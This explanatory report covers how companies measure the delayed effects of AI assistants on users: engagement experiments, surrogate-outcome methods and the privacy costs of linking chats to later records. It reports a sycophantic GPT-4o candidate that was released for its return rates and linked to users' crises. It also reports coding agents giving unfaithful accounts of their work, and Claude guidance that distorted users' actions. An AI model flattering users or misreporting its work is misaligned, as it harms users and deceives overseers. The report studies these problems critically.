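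Tests can overestimate even a real rise in retention. In each of eight rounds, Zhu and colleagues tested up to three new sets of instructions for about 48 hours and kept the best one if it beat the current set. The measured gains compounded to 29.4%, but a statistical correction lowered the estimate to 13.2%.

The correction is for the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-scoring option to score best partly by luck. Suppose three new versions are exactly as good as the old one, and chance independently shifts each one's measured gain by about 3%. The best of the three will appear about 2.5% better on average. Picking the best of three in eight successive rounds would produce an apparent gain of about 22% with no real improvement. To avoid this, a company can test the final version against the original on a fresh group of users.

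### Chatbots trained for engagement

Companies that make social chatbots have used these signals more directly. An early example is the work by Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, and a reward model trained on past users' behaviour picked one. The team tried three versions of the reward model on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared each with having no reward model:

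| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase brings that to about 13%.

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention, so a company can't assume that longer sessions will bring more people back. Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the team added a one-second delay to replies, conversations became 3% shorter.

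Return visits are a fairly natural measure of success for entertainment, as they are for a television series. But Chai's experiments measured only engagement, so they can't show whether staying for a month left people better or worse off.

Meta later did similar work on a larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved the AI characters people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta compared eight new models with a baseline in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of the models increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth.

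Nie and colleagues also tried to predict five kinds of user behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-down or writing feedback, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences and used only two predictions to choose training examples: a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes. A reply within ten minutes is much closer to an immediate rating than to a delayed outcome, although it comes from the same logs as retention.

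### OpenAI's return-rate targets

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a company relying on return rates. For the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure inside the company.

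That month, OpenAI A/B tested several candidates for the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. According to four employees, one candidate, called HH internally, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released it over the objections of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought its replies did too much to keep conversations going.

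The sycophantic model did better on both immediate preferences and daily returns. A company can't treat return visits as an independent check on ratings if flattery raises both. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report how much the return rate rose or how long the test lasted, so the effect might have faded by day 30.

The investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. For some users, the chatbot had become an echo chamber that they returned to daily, for many hours at a time. These users would have raised the return rate until they stopped coming back. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

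In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI, which describes its aim as "healthy engagement," could meet that goal by attracting new people or getting existing users to come more often, whether or not anyone was better off.

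OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Trying new kinds of task is better evidence of usefulness than return visits alone, because people who got nothing from their first few tasks would be less likely to try others.

However, OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so the total can never fall. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) instead divided each user's history into quarters and counted the kinds of request in each. Between the first quarter and the last, variety fell by about 10–30% among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot but rose among less active users in WildChat, a dataset of people's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's total could have risen even for the Bing users, because it goes up whenever someone tries a new kind of request.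 A narrower range isn't necessarily a bad sign, because people may have learned which tasks the assistant does well.

### What returning users write

Some users return and say what happened, as in "it worked, thanks" or "I regret sending that." These messages report a delayed outcome in the user's own words, and it is often clear which answer they refer to.

Programmers do this often because they can test an answer quickly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 849 messages from people who had challenged an AI agent's account of its own work. About 40% expressed dissatisfaction, versus 18% in a comparison sample. Some also contained test results. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a problem, and after further attempts the user wrote that the code was "still failing in CI", the automated checks that run when code changes.

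Many messages contain no evidence about the outcome. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) therefore sorts developers' next prompts into "satisfied", "unsatisfied" and "cannot judge". If someone pastes in a new error message without comment, or moves on to an unrelated question, the label is usually "cannot judge". Without that third category, a classifier would have to guess whether these users were satisfied. Even genuine complaints can be hard to learn from, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes such feedback as a noisy signal for training.

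### How Anthropic looked for regret

The most detailed search for later regret is in the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, discussed earlier for its findings on ratings. They took about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and analysed them in three steps:

1. A small model discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine debugging. About 110,000 remained.
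2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged how likely each conversation was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.
3. If the risk was moderate or severe, Opus looked for evidence that the distortion had actually happened.

An action counted only if there was evidence that the user took it because of Claude's guidance and either regretted it or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgement. "I sent the email you wrote and it backfired" would count, but "I made a terrible decision last week" would not, because nothing connects the decision to Claude. Plans and regret about failed code didn't count. Opus was supposed to answer "Unknown" if the evidence was unclear.

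Opus found such cases in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. It found signs that someone had adopted a false belief in 0.048%, or about 720. The test for beliefs didn't require regret, and most of these people still held the belief, so a search for regret alone would have missed them.

The 270 cases come from roughly 13,000 conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorted action. If Opus wrongly flagged 1% of those conversations, about 130 of the cases would be false alarms. The researchers had only a handful of real examples to check this step against. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more cases in such a large dataset. That argument is reasonable, but the exact false-alarm rate is still uncertain.

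The true rate could also be much higher. Sharma and colleagues call their figures a likely lower bound, because people may regret something without telling Claude. They also analysed each conversation separately. If someone opened a new chat to write that last week's message had ended her relationship, Opus had no access to the earlier advice and might have returned "Unknown". Anthropic suggests studying user-level patterns, which would help with such cases.

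In the separate set of rated conversations described earlier, about 80% got a thumbs-up, but the share was much lower in conversations where the user had already acted and regretted it. Those low ratings are effectively hindsight ratings, since the user expressed regret before rating the conversation. But different people gave the high and low ratings, so the study doesn't show how any one person's opinion changed.

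An assistant could also ask users what happened. Sharma and colleagues propose that assistants check in with users from time to time, as people do with each other. When the woman with the job offer returns for help with a spreadsheet, the assistant might ask whether she took the job. More return visits would then include a report of the outcome, but this method would still miss people who don't return.

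### The people who never come back

Suppose 200 people act on an assistant's advice about a quarrel, and it goes well for 100 and badly for the other 100. If 20 of the first group and five of the second write again about what happened, the success rate in the logs will be 80%, although the true rate is 50%. For code, the rate in the logs is probably too low instead, because people whose program works have no reason to mention it. If five of 100 successes and 60 of 100 failures lead to another message, the apparent success rate is about 8%.

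Some people leave because the assistant disappointed them. *RAW* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues (2020) in which a single failure to move the conversation forward preceded about 45% of long-term departures from a chatbot. That figure leaves out people who experienced the same failure and stayed, so we can't use it to tell how much failures increase departures.

*RAW* proposes a way to estimate the effect of a refusal. Because its replies are partly random, a model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Researchers can match such requests in the logs and compare how often users continue the conversation. This comes close to a randomised trial, but it only measures whether users leave that conversation, not whether they return next month.

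The last conversation before someone leaves can also suggest why they left. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest predictors that a person would stop using ChatGPT, so a company could count departures after a complaint separately from departures after a thank-you. But if the woman thanks the assistant, takes the job and loses it in the third month, her departure is still counted as following a thank-you. And if someone stops using the assistant because she is in hospital, the logs look the same as if her problem had been solved.

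To find out, the company has to contact people outside the product. In the two-model example, it could contact a random 100 of the 400 absent users in each group. Suppose all of them answer, and 60 of model A's users and 55 of model B's have solved their problem. Scaled to all 400, that is about 240 people for model A and 220 for model B. Adding those who returned with new tasks gives 690 for model A and 460 for model B, even though both models have 60% retention.

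## Predicting long-term outcomes from early signals

A company has usually replaced a model by the time it has followed that model's users for a year. Meta, for example, tested eight new models for its AI characters in about nine months. One-year outcomes would have come too late to inform decisions about any of those models.

Researchers can predict a later outcome from early signals instead of waiting to observe it. Medical researchers have long used surrogates, which are early measurements that substitute for an outcome nobody has observed yet, such as tumour size in place of survival.

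### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to combine several early signals into one prediction. It needs two sets of data. The older set has people's early signals and their later outcomes. The newer set comes from an experiment, where the company knows which model each person got and what their early signals were, but not yet how things turned out. The method has three steps:

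1. In the older data, estimate the average outcome for people with given signals and traits. In symbols this is E[Y | S, X], where Y is the later outcome, S is the early signals, and X is anything measured beforehand, such as age or the kind of problem. This estimate is the surrogate index.
2. In the new experiment, use the index to predict an outcome for each person in both groups.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the average for people with the new model.

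Suppose the outcome is whether a user has solved her problem by day 30, and the only signal is whether she gave the answer the top rating. In the older data, 70% of top-raters and 40% of everyone else solved their problem. In the new experiment, 50% of users give the old model the top rating and 60% give it to the new one. The predictions are:

Old model: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

New model: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58%

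So the new model should add 3 percentage points. You can calculate this more quickly by multiplying the 10-point rise in top ratings by the 30-point gap between top-raters and others. With several signals, a regression gives each one its own weight.

### What has to be true

Because chance decides who gets which model, the rise in ratings is a real effect of the new model. Getting from ratings to outcomes takes two more assumptions:

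- Surrogacy means that the new model affects the outcome only through the measured signals. Two similar people who give the same rating must have the same prospects, whichever model they used.
- Comparability means that the relation between signals and outcomes in the older data still holds in the new experiment.

Surrogacy also fails if the link between ratings and outcomes is partly due to confounding. For instance, people with easy problems may be more likely both to give a top rating and to solve the problem anyway. If confounding explains half of the 30-point gap, the new model would add only 1.5 points.

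Comparability is a particular problem for AI assistants. To predict a one-year outcome, a company needs data from people who rated answers at least a year ago, and those answers probably came from a model it has since replaced. For a 30-day outcome, it can use data from the current model. The index is therefore most trustworthy over short periods, when the company needs it less.

The two datasets can't show whether these assumptions hold, because neither contains the model, the signals and the outcome for the same person. Athey and colleagues therefore tried the method on an experiment whose result they already knew. A job-training programme in Riverside, California, in the late 1980s raised participants' employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set aside the later Riverside data and tried to predict that figure from early employment, earnings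 and welfare payments. For the older dataset, they used data from 13,725 people in three other parts of California.

| Riverside data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index's prediction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First six quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First twelve quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the early effect was nearly twice the nine-year average because the programme's benefits later faded, while the surrogate index was close to that average. After one quarter, though, the index was far too low, and a researcher working at the time would not have known that six quarters was long enough. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in past studies, so that later researchers don't have to guess.

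The estimate also depended mostly on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the first six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

### When flattery earns the extra ratings

Now suppose the new model gets its extra top ratings by flattering people and is no better at solving their problems. Of every 100 users, ten who would have given a lower rating now give the top one, but their chance of success is still 40%. The success rate among top-raters drops from 70% to 65% (39 out of 60), and 55% of all users still solve their problem, without the predicted gain of 3 points.

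The new model could also lower the success rate. If flattered users check the answers less carefully, perhaps only 60% of those who give the top rating succeed. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40%, or 52%, which is 3 points lower than with the old model. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which the new model improves the surrogate (here, the rating) and people with a better surrogate have better outcomes, but the overall outcome still gets worse.

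The company could not detect the problem from its margin of error. With 10,000 users per group, the predicted gain would be 3 points, give or take about 0.4. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cautions that such narrow intervals account for statistical noise but not for the chance that the assumptions are wrong.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. In this example, they would be:

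- People who give higher ratings do at least as well as people who give lower ones.
- The new model doesn't lower ratings.
- Among people who give the same rating, those with the new model do at least as well as those with the old one.

A company can check the first two with data it already has. The third fails here (60% against 70% among top-raters), but the company has to measure some later outcomes to find that out.

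The surrogate paradox can occur even if the signal causes better outcomes, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains. Suppose the signal is whether a user writes a plan, and plans help everyone. Out of every 100 users, the new model leads 20 more to write a plan, which raises each one's chance of solving their problem by 10 percentage points. But its long answers deter another 10 from writing a plan, which would have raised each one's chance by 50 points. On average, the new model produces ten more plans but three fewer solved problems (20 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.5 = −3).

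Using more signals improves the prediction. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clickbait gets clicks from people with no interest in buying, so adding the time they spend on the website makes the prediction more accurate. An AI company could similarly combine the rating with the user's answer to a question two weeks later about what they did. Flattery can probably raise the rating more easily than it can improve the later answer.

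### Evidence from online services

Much of the evidence on early signals comes from streaming, search and social media companies, which run thousands of A/B tests a year. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, covering 1,098 versions. They predicted each version's effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of data, and the predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

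Always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the two-month results was not significant, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Launch decisions are a more useful measure. For every 100 versions that the two-month data would have justified launching, Netflix would have launched about 65 based on the two-week prediction, plus about 17 that the two-month data did not justify. None of the mistaken launches was significantly harmful. Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 50% more tests, which is feasible when each test takes two weeks instead of two months.

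The task was also fairly easy because the researchers predicted an outcome from its own early values, and the first 14 days were part of the 63-day average.

Showing more search ads raises Google's revenue immediately, but people who see poor ads learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated the two effects by showing groups of users different ads, typically for about three months, and then showing everyone the same ads. Any difference in clicking between the groups after that had to come from what people had learned.

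The team used a few of these studies to build a model that predicts long-term effects from ad quality. The model worked for many changes to the ad system, but the effects of changes to the page's design were much harder to predict. Partly because of this research, Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half over two years.

The same relation may not hold at another company. Stanford GSB describes an experiment by Sahni and Zhang at a different search engine, where people who saw fewer prominent ads gradually used the service less.

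Early results can also show the correct direction of an effect but misstate its size. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, a music service. After 21 months, listeners' response to extra ads was three times as strong as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

Complete reversals seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who largely agreed that early and late effects usually point the same way. Systematic public evidence is scarce, though, and the exceptions they list include several changes to the quality of content:

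| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar material for some users | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |

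### What carries over to assistants

Flattery resembles clickbait more than it resembles a typical change to Netflix's recommendations, because flattery and clickbait both appeal to people immediately and may disappoint them later. So although reversals are rare across all A/B tests, that is only mildly reassuring about a model that gets higher ratings by agreeing with people.

Google's design would work well for assistants. A company could give one group a flattering model and another a blunter one for three months, then give both groups the same model for two weeks. If the first group then asked fewer questions about the answers, or accepted more of them unchanged, they would have learned that habit from the flattering model. The company could measure this from its logs.

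Netflix's approach is harder to copy because it depends on having an early version of the outcome, which Netflix gets for every user by recording viewing every day. The woman with the job offer makes her decision once, and nobody can tell after two weeks whether a new career worked out. Sigerson and colleagues say that early values of the outcome work poorly for infrequent, one-time events. Well-being can be measured early, but in the British advice trial the improvement right after the chat had largely disappeared by the follow-up.

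People also keep using an assistant after the early signals have been collected. If a model gives someone bad advice in the fourth month, signals from the first two weeks can't reflect its effect, so surrogacy fails even if the company measured everything perfectly at the start. This is less of a problem for one piece of advice about one decision.

### Surrogates for language-model products

A few companies have begun to test whether early scores predict how language-model products perform with real users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Nubank, a digital bank. Before launching a new version of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries, the team had a language model grade its conversations for failures such as not checking delivery data. Versions with fewer failures got better satisfaction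 scores from customers. The two best versions had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower than the original's and satisfaction scores 37 points higher.

This is encouraging, but customers gave the scores immediately after the chat, so the study predicted an immediate rating rather than a delayed outcome. It also included only about ten versions, and the team had used the failure scores to reject unpromising ones.

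*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether users who give higher ratings have better outcomes, and whether changes that raise ratings more also improve outcomes more. A company deciding on a release needs to answer the second question, and a positive answer to the first doesn't guarantee a positive answer to the second. To find out, the company needs many past changes for which it measured the effects on both ratings and outcomes.

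A company with data on enough past changes can decide when to skip the A/B test. Schultzberg gives the example of an invented customer-support agent with 200 past changes, where gains on an offline test explain 60% of the variation in real effects. To keep the risk of launching a useless or harmful change at 10% or less, the company could launch without an A/B test only if the offline score rose by at least 2.9 points. It could drop a change if the score fell by more than about 3 points. About 80% of changes would fall between these thresholds and still need an A/B test, even though the offline score is a fairly strong surrogate for the real effect.

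Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real headline tests from the website Upworthy. A language model rated how informative each headline was, but the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip an A/B test, so every headline would have been tested. Informative headlines don't necessarily attract clicks, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would work with better-matched scores. But the method did avoid launching any headline based on a score that barely predicted clicks.

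A language model used as a judge can introduce another error. If it marks 90% of the old version's good answers as good but only 87% of the new version's, a real improvement of 2 percentage points can look like a decline of 0.25 points. Grading more answers doesn't help, because the judge's bias against the new version stays the same.

Some companies may want to replace the early users with simulated ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that predicting long-term outcomes this way requires two surrogates in a row. The simulated users have to predict what real people do in the short term, and that short-term behavior has to predict what happens to those people later.

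### Checking the predictions

A company can find out whether a surrogate works only by waiting for some real outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with customers' revenue over 18 months. Once the researchers had more than a month of data, the surrogate index's estimates were indistinguishable from the effect they eventually measured. For an assistant, a reasonable routine would have five steps:

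1. Before each release, write down the predicted effect on the later outcome.
2. For some releases, keep a holdout group on the old model for six months or a year. Choose these releases at random, because a company that follows up only its most promising models won't learn how well the surrogate detects bad ones.
3. When the outcomes arrive, compare them with the predictions.
4. After every major model change, check whether people with the same early signals still do equally well with the old and new models.
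5. Stop using a surrogate when its predictions drift away from the results, under a rule set in advance.

The third step takes a lot of people. With 1,000 answers per group, the measured difference in solved problems is uncertain by about 4.4 percentage points either way, so a company couldn't tell a gain of 3 points from no gain. With 10,000 answers per group, the uncertainty is about 1.4 points.

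Comparing predictions with results across many releases can also mislead. If chance puts more contented people in one group, that group may have both higher ratings and better outcomes, and the two effects will then look related even if no release changed anything. To avoid this, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each experiment's users at random, then measuring the effect on the signal in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other.

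The fourth step can catch a problem sooner. In the flattery example, the overall success rate fell from 55% to 52%, and a company would need about 4,400 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Among people who gave a top rating, the rate fell from 70% to 60%, and the company would need only about 650 answers per group for the same chance of detecting it. The company could therefore discover at day 30 that a top rating no longer predicts success as well as it did. It should then stop relying on the old prediction, though this drop doesn't prove that the new model is harmful. A drop also appears when flattery merely attracts top ratings from people who were unlikely to succeed.

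For the fifth step, the company might retire a surrogate if it predicts a gain and the holdout group shows a clear loss, or if its predictions are too high for three releases in a row. Small errors matter because, as Ting and Hung (2025) warn in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, a bias worth accepting in one experiment may accumulate over many. If a surrogate overstates the gain from each release by half a point, after ten releases the company will believe its users are five points better off than they are.

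A company that starts launching models based on early signals alone also stops collecting the outcomes it needs for these checks. Schultzberg proposes running a full experiment on a random share of the changes that seem safe to launch. Without these experiments, the surrogate could stop predicting long-term outcomes, and the remaining A/B tests might look exactly as they did before.

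## Linking conversations to later records and what it costs in privacy

To test whether early signals predict later outcomes, researchers need both for the same people. This requires linkage, which means joining a conversation to a survey answer or record from months later. Linkage makes most follow-up studies more informative, but it also creates a file that many users would not want to exist.

### What a link needs

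Suppose a company wants to know whether the woman with the job offer earned more six months after an assistant advised her to accept. It needs a second source of data, such as her payslips, an identifier that appears in both the conversation data and that source, and somewhere to store the conversation data until the later records arrive.

A user's email address would work as the identifier. Companies often scramble such addresses into codes, but this protects people less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of email addresses and the scrambling method can scramble the list and look for matches. A random code is safer, especially if a separate organisation holds the table that connects codes to people and destroys it when the study ends.

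Linking a conversation to later records can reveal things that neither source reveals alone. For example, a chat might show that someone was thinking of leaving her job for another offer, and her payslips show where she works. If she turned the offer down, an employer who saw the linked records would learn that she had nearly left.

Hackers can steal whatever the company stores, and courts can demand it. The company can reduce this risk by having a classifier reduce each transcript to a few labels on the first day (job offer, advised to accept, thumbs-up) and then deleting the text. But without the text, nobody could later check the labels or look for a harm that the team hadn't thought of.

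Removing names doesn't make a long record anonymous. A file might show whether each of 100,000 users discussed each of five topics in each of four months. Those 20 yes-or-no facts per user allow about a million patterns (2²⁰). If all patterns were equally likely, about 91% of users would have a unique one. Real habits are less varied, so the share would be lower. Still, a man who knows that his colleague asked about visas in March and divorce in April might find her row, and each extra month of follow-up makes that easier.

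### Other people's secrets

Conversations also contain information about people who never agreed to its collection. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected 138,231 ChatGPT conversations from 300 volunteers and used GPT-4o to label the personal information in them. Users' messages mentioned family or friends in 12.8% of exchanges, or around 100,000, and health in 11.7%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o's labels were right about 79% of the time in a hand-checked sample.

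A volunteer can consent to share her own diagnosis, but not her sister's. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping only labels about the volunteer, unless the outcome concerns the relationship, such as whether the sisters made up after a quarrel.

### Speaking less freely

People may write differently when they know someone is following them. Mitchell and colleagues list this as a weakness of controlled studies, where participants know researchers are logging their chats.

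A notice telling users they are being tracked could make a product look safer than it is. Suppose 10% of users have a partner who threatens them, and 40% of those users would normally tell the assistant. The logs would show disclosures from 4% of all users. If the notice halves the number who speak up, that figure drops to 2%, though nobody is safer. The users who keep quiet also get worse advice, because the assistant doesn't know about the threats.

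It is unclear how strong this observer effect is with chatbots. Karnam and colleagues compared their volunteers with frequent users of WildChat, a free chatbot service whose users know that their conversations will be shared. The volunteers donated conversations they had already had, which averaged 6.0 exchanges each, compared with 2.6 in WildChat. The researchers argue that WildChat is prone to the effect, but people may just use a free third-party site for shorter tasks.

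*Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of privacy controls in chatbots that interview people, points out that reminders during a conversation might discourage people from speaking. A company could measure this effect by randomly varying how often it reminds consenting participants that a study is running, then comparing how often they bring up sensitive subjects. Frequent reminders are the most honest way to run a study, but they may also distort its results the most.

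### What researchers can learn without joining records

Anonymous follow-up questions are the least intrusive option. If a company has randomly assigned users to two versions of an assistant, it can email each group a survey link that contains only the letter A or B. It then learns the average outcome for each version without knowing who answered.

The company loses some precision because it can't adjust for how each person was doing beforehand, as it could under the job-offer plan. It also can't tell which kinds of users benefited unless it asks them in the survey.

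Without random assignment, unlinked data are much weaker. Suppose logs show that half of an assistant's users chat every day, and an anonymous survey shows that half of all users are lonely. Both totals could be true whether every daily user is lonely or none of them are.

Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, deliberately kept survey answers separate from donated chat logs. The survey had 93 respondents, but the main comparison used 24 survey answers and 24 logs. Typical daily use was similar in the two groups. However, the share of people who described their usual prompt as a short paragraph was about 54 percentage points higher than the share whose logs showed this, and the logs contained many more one-line prompts. A gap that large suggests people misremember how they type. Because the answers and logs were kept separate, the study can't show which people misremember,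 or whether they also misjudge how much the assistant helps them.

The next step up is an opt-in panel, in which people agree to let researchers link their answers over time and perhaps add some usage data. Anthropic already has the beginnings of one in its research tool Interviewer. Under the tool's privacy notice, the company may combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may analyse repeat interviews together to see how views change. A panel can follow someone through a whole career decision, but only if they join and stay in it.

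### Donated chat histories

Researchers outside the AI companies can ask users for their chat histories. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues recruited ChatGPT users who had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and showed them how to request their data. The researchers paid each user $5 for their conversations, another $2 for a survey, and up to $5 for optional files.

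The team didn't collect the file with names and contact details, and it promised to delete everything within three years of the project's end. It used GPT-4o to label the conversations partly because OpenAI already had them, so no new company would see the text.

The donated histories run from December 2022 to January 2026, and the average volunteer had been active for 714 days. A researcher who started a cohort today would wait nearly two years for histories that long. One of the optional files lists the replies each user had rated, so researchers could ask a donor how a piece of advice turned out and compare her answer with the thumbs-up she gave at the time.

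People who donate two years of conversations for $5 may have less to hide than other users, and they can delete embarrassing conversations before donating. The files also become more sensitive as people use the assistant for longer. Early in the period, 60–70% of the active volunteers disclosed something personal, and by mid-2025 more than 90% did.

### Classifiers that report only totals

A company can also analyse conversations without letting its researchers read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. For each conversation, Claude answers a question such as "What task is the user asking for?" and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then summarises each remaining cluster, and a final check removes summaries that still contain private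 information.

On 19,476 invented chats with known subjects, Clio recovered the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Clio's privacy protections are strong in ordinary use, but they depend on language models following instructions, which nobody can guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), an outside test on a local copy of Clio, recovered medical facts from some invented chats, though from fewer as the dataset grew.

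In 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic reports that the Stanford team found people handing over consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. That is a good reason to measure what happens later, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio analyses only what happens in conversations, not what people do afterwards, and that it misses rare events.

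Researchers also have trouble noticing when a question produces misleading results, because none of them can read the conversations. The outside teams first tested their questions on the public WildChat data, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), staff removed one of the Oxford team's questions because they suspected that its wording had misled Claude. Claude also tends to find a problem in every conversation if the question doesn't allow for "nothing notable", so a company that asked "How did this advice harm the user?" would overcount harm.

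Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the studies' results and failed. But each study drew its own random sample from a fixed period, so nobody could follow one person from study to study. The audit is therefore reassuring about studies of a single period but provides little evidence about the risk of linking conversations to later records. Anthropic says it would revisit its assessment of the risks if it supported research that follows users over time.

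### Clean rooms

A clean room is a secure system in which two organisations can combine their data without either seeing the other's records. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used one to compare the messages of about 130,000 users with data on their occupations and education that a vendor had gathered from public sources.

A committee of six co-authors, and then the data partner, had to approve every analysis. The clean room released figures only for groups of at least 100 users. If the sample had included 99 anaesthesiologists, the clean room would have withheld their figures or merged them into a broader group such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted the employment data when the study ended.

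The study found that educated people in well-paid professional jobs were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. It did not measure what happened to users after a conversation, but a company could do so with the same arrangement. The company could record which model each user had in January, then query the clean room in July for the share of each model's users who had changed jobs, without ever seeing an individual's job history.

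Chatterji and colleagues excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages. That is a sensible precaution, but someone might be willing to help train a model and still object to a vendor looking up her job.

Minimum group sizes don't prevent every leak. If a clean room releases the average salary of 101 people and then the average for 100 of them, anyone can work out the remaining person's salary. Human reviewers may catch such a pair of requests, but they are less likely to notice a leak spread over hundreds of tables. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) cites a theorem showing that releasing too many statistics too accurately risks letting someone reconstruct the underlying records.

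Direct joining gives researchers a file with a row for each person that contains both usage and outcome. The Danish study of chatbots and earnings described earlier joined surveys and government records this way. This method is the most informative because researchers can adjust for each person's history and look for unexpected patterns. It also does the most damage if someone misuses or steals the file.

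### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy replaces these case-by-case precautions with a mathematical limit on what a published figure can reveal about any one person. The usual method is to add random noise to the figure. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that differ by one record. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

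Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure, which the examples below set to zero. With ε at 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one woman's record can make any published result at most 10.5% more likely. A snoop can therefore learn very little about her from the result.

Suppose the company wants to publish how many of 1,000 users regret taking a job. Because one person can change that count by at most one, the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people, whatever the size of the group. That is 1.4 percentage points for a group of 1,000, but 28 points for a group of 50.

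| People in the group | Typical sampling error (points) | Typical privacy noise at ε = 0.1 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 28 |

The sampling errors assume that half the group has the outcome, and the noise figures assume that the group's size is public. Above about 800 people, sampling error is larger than the error from the added noise. For 1,000 people, the loss of precision from noise is noticeable but bearable, because about 1,500 people with noise give the same precision as 1,000 without it.

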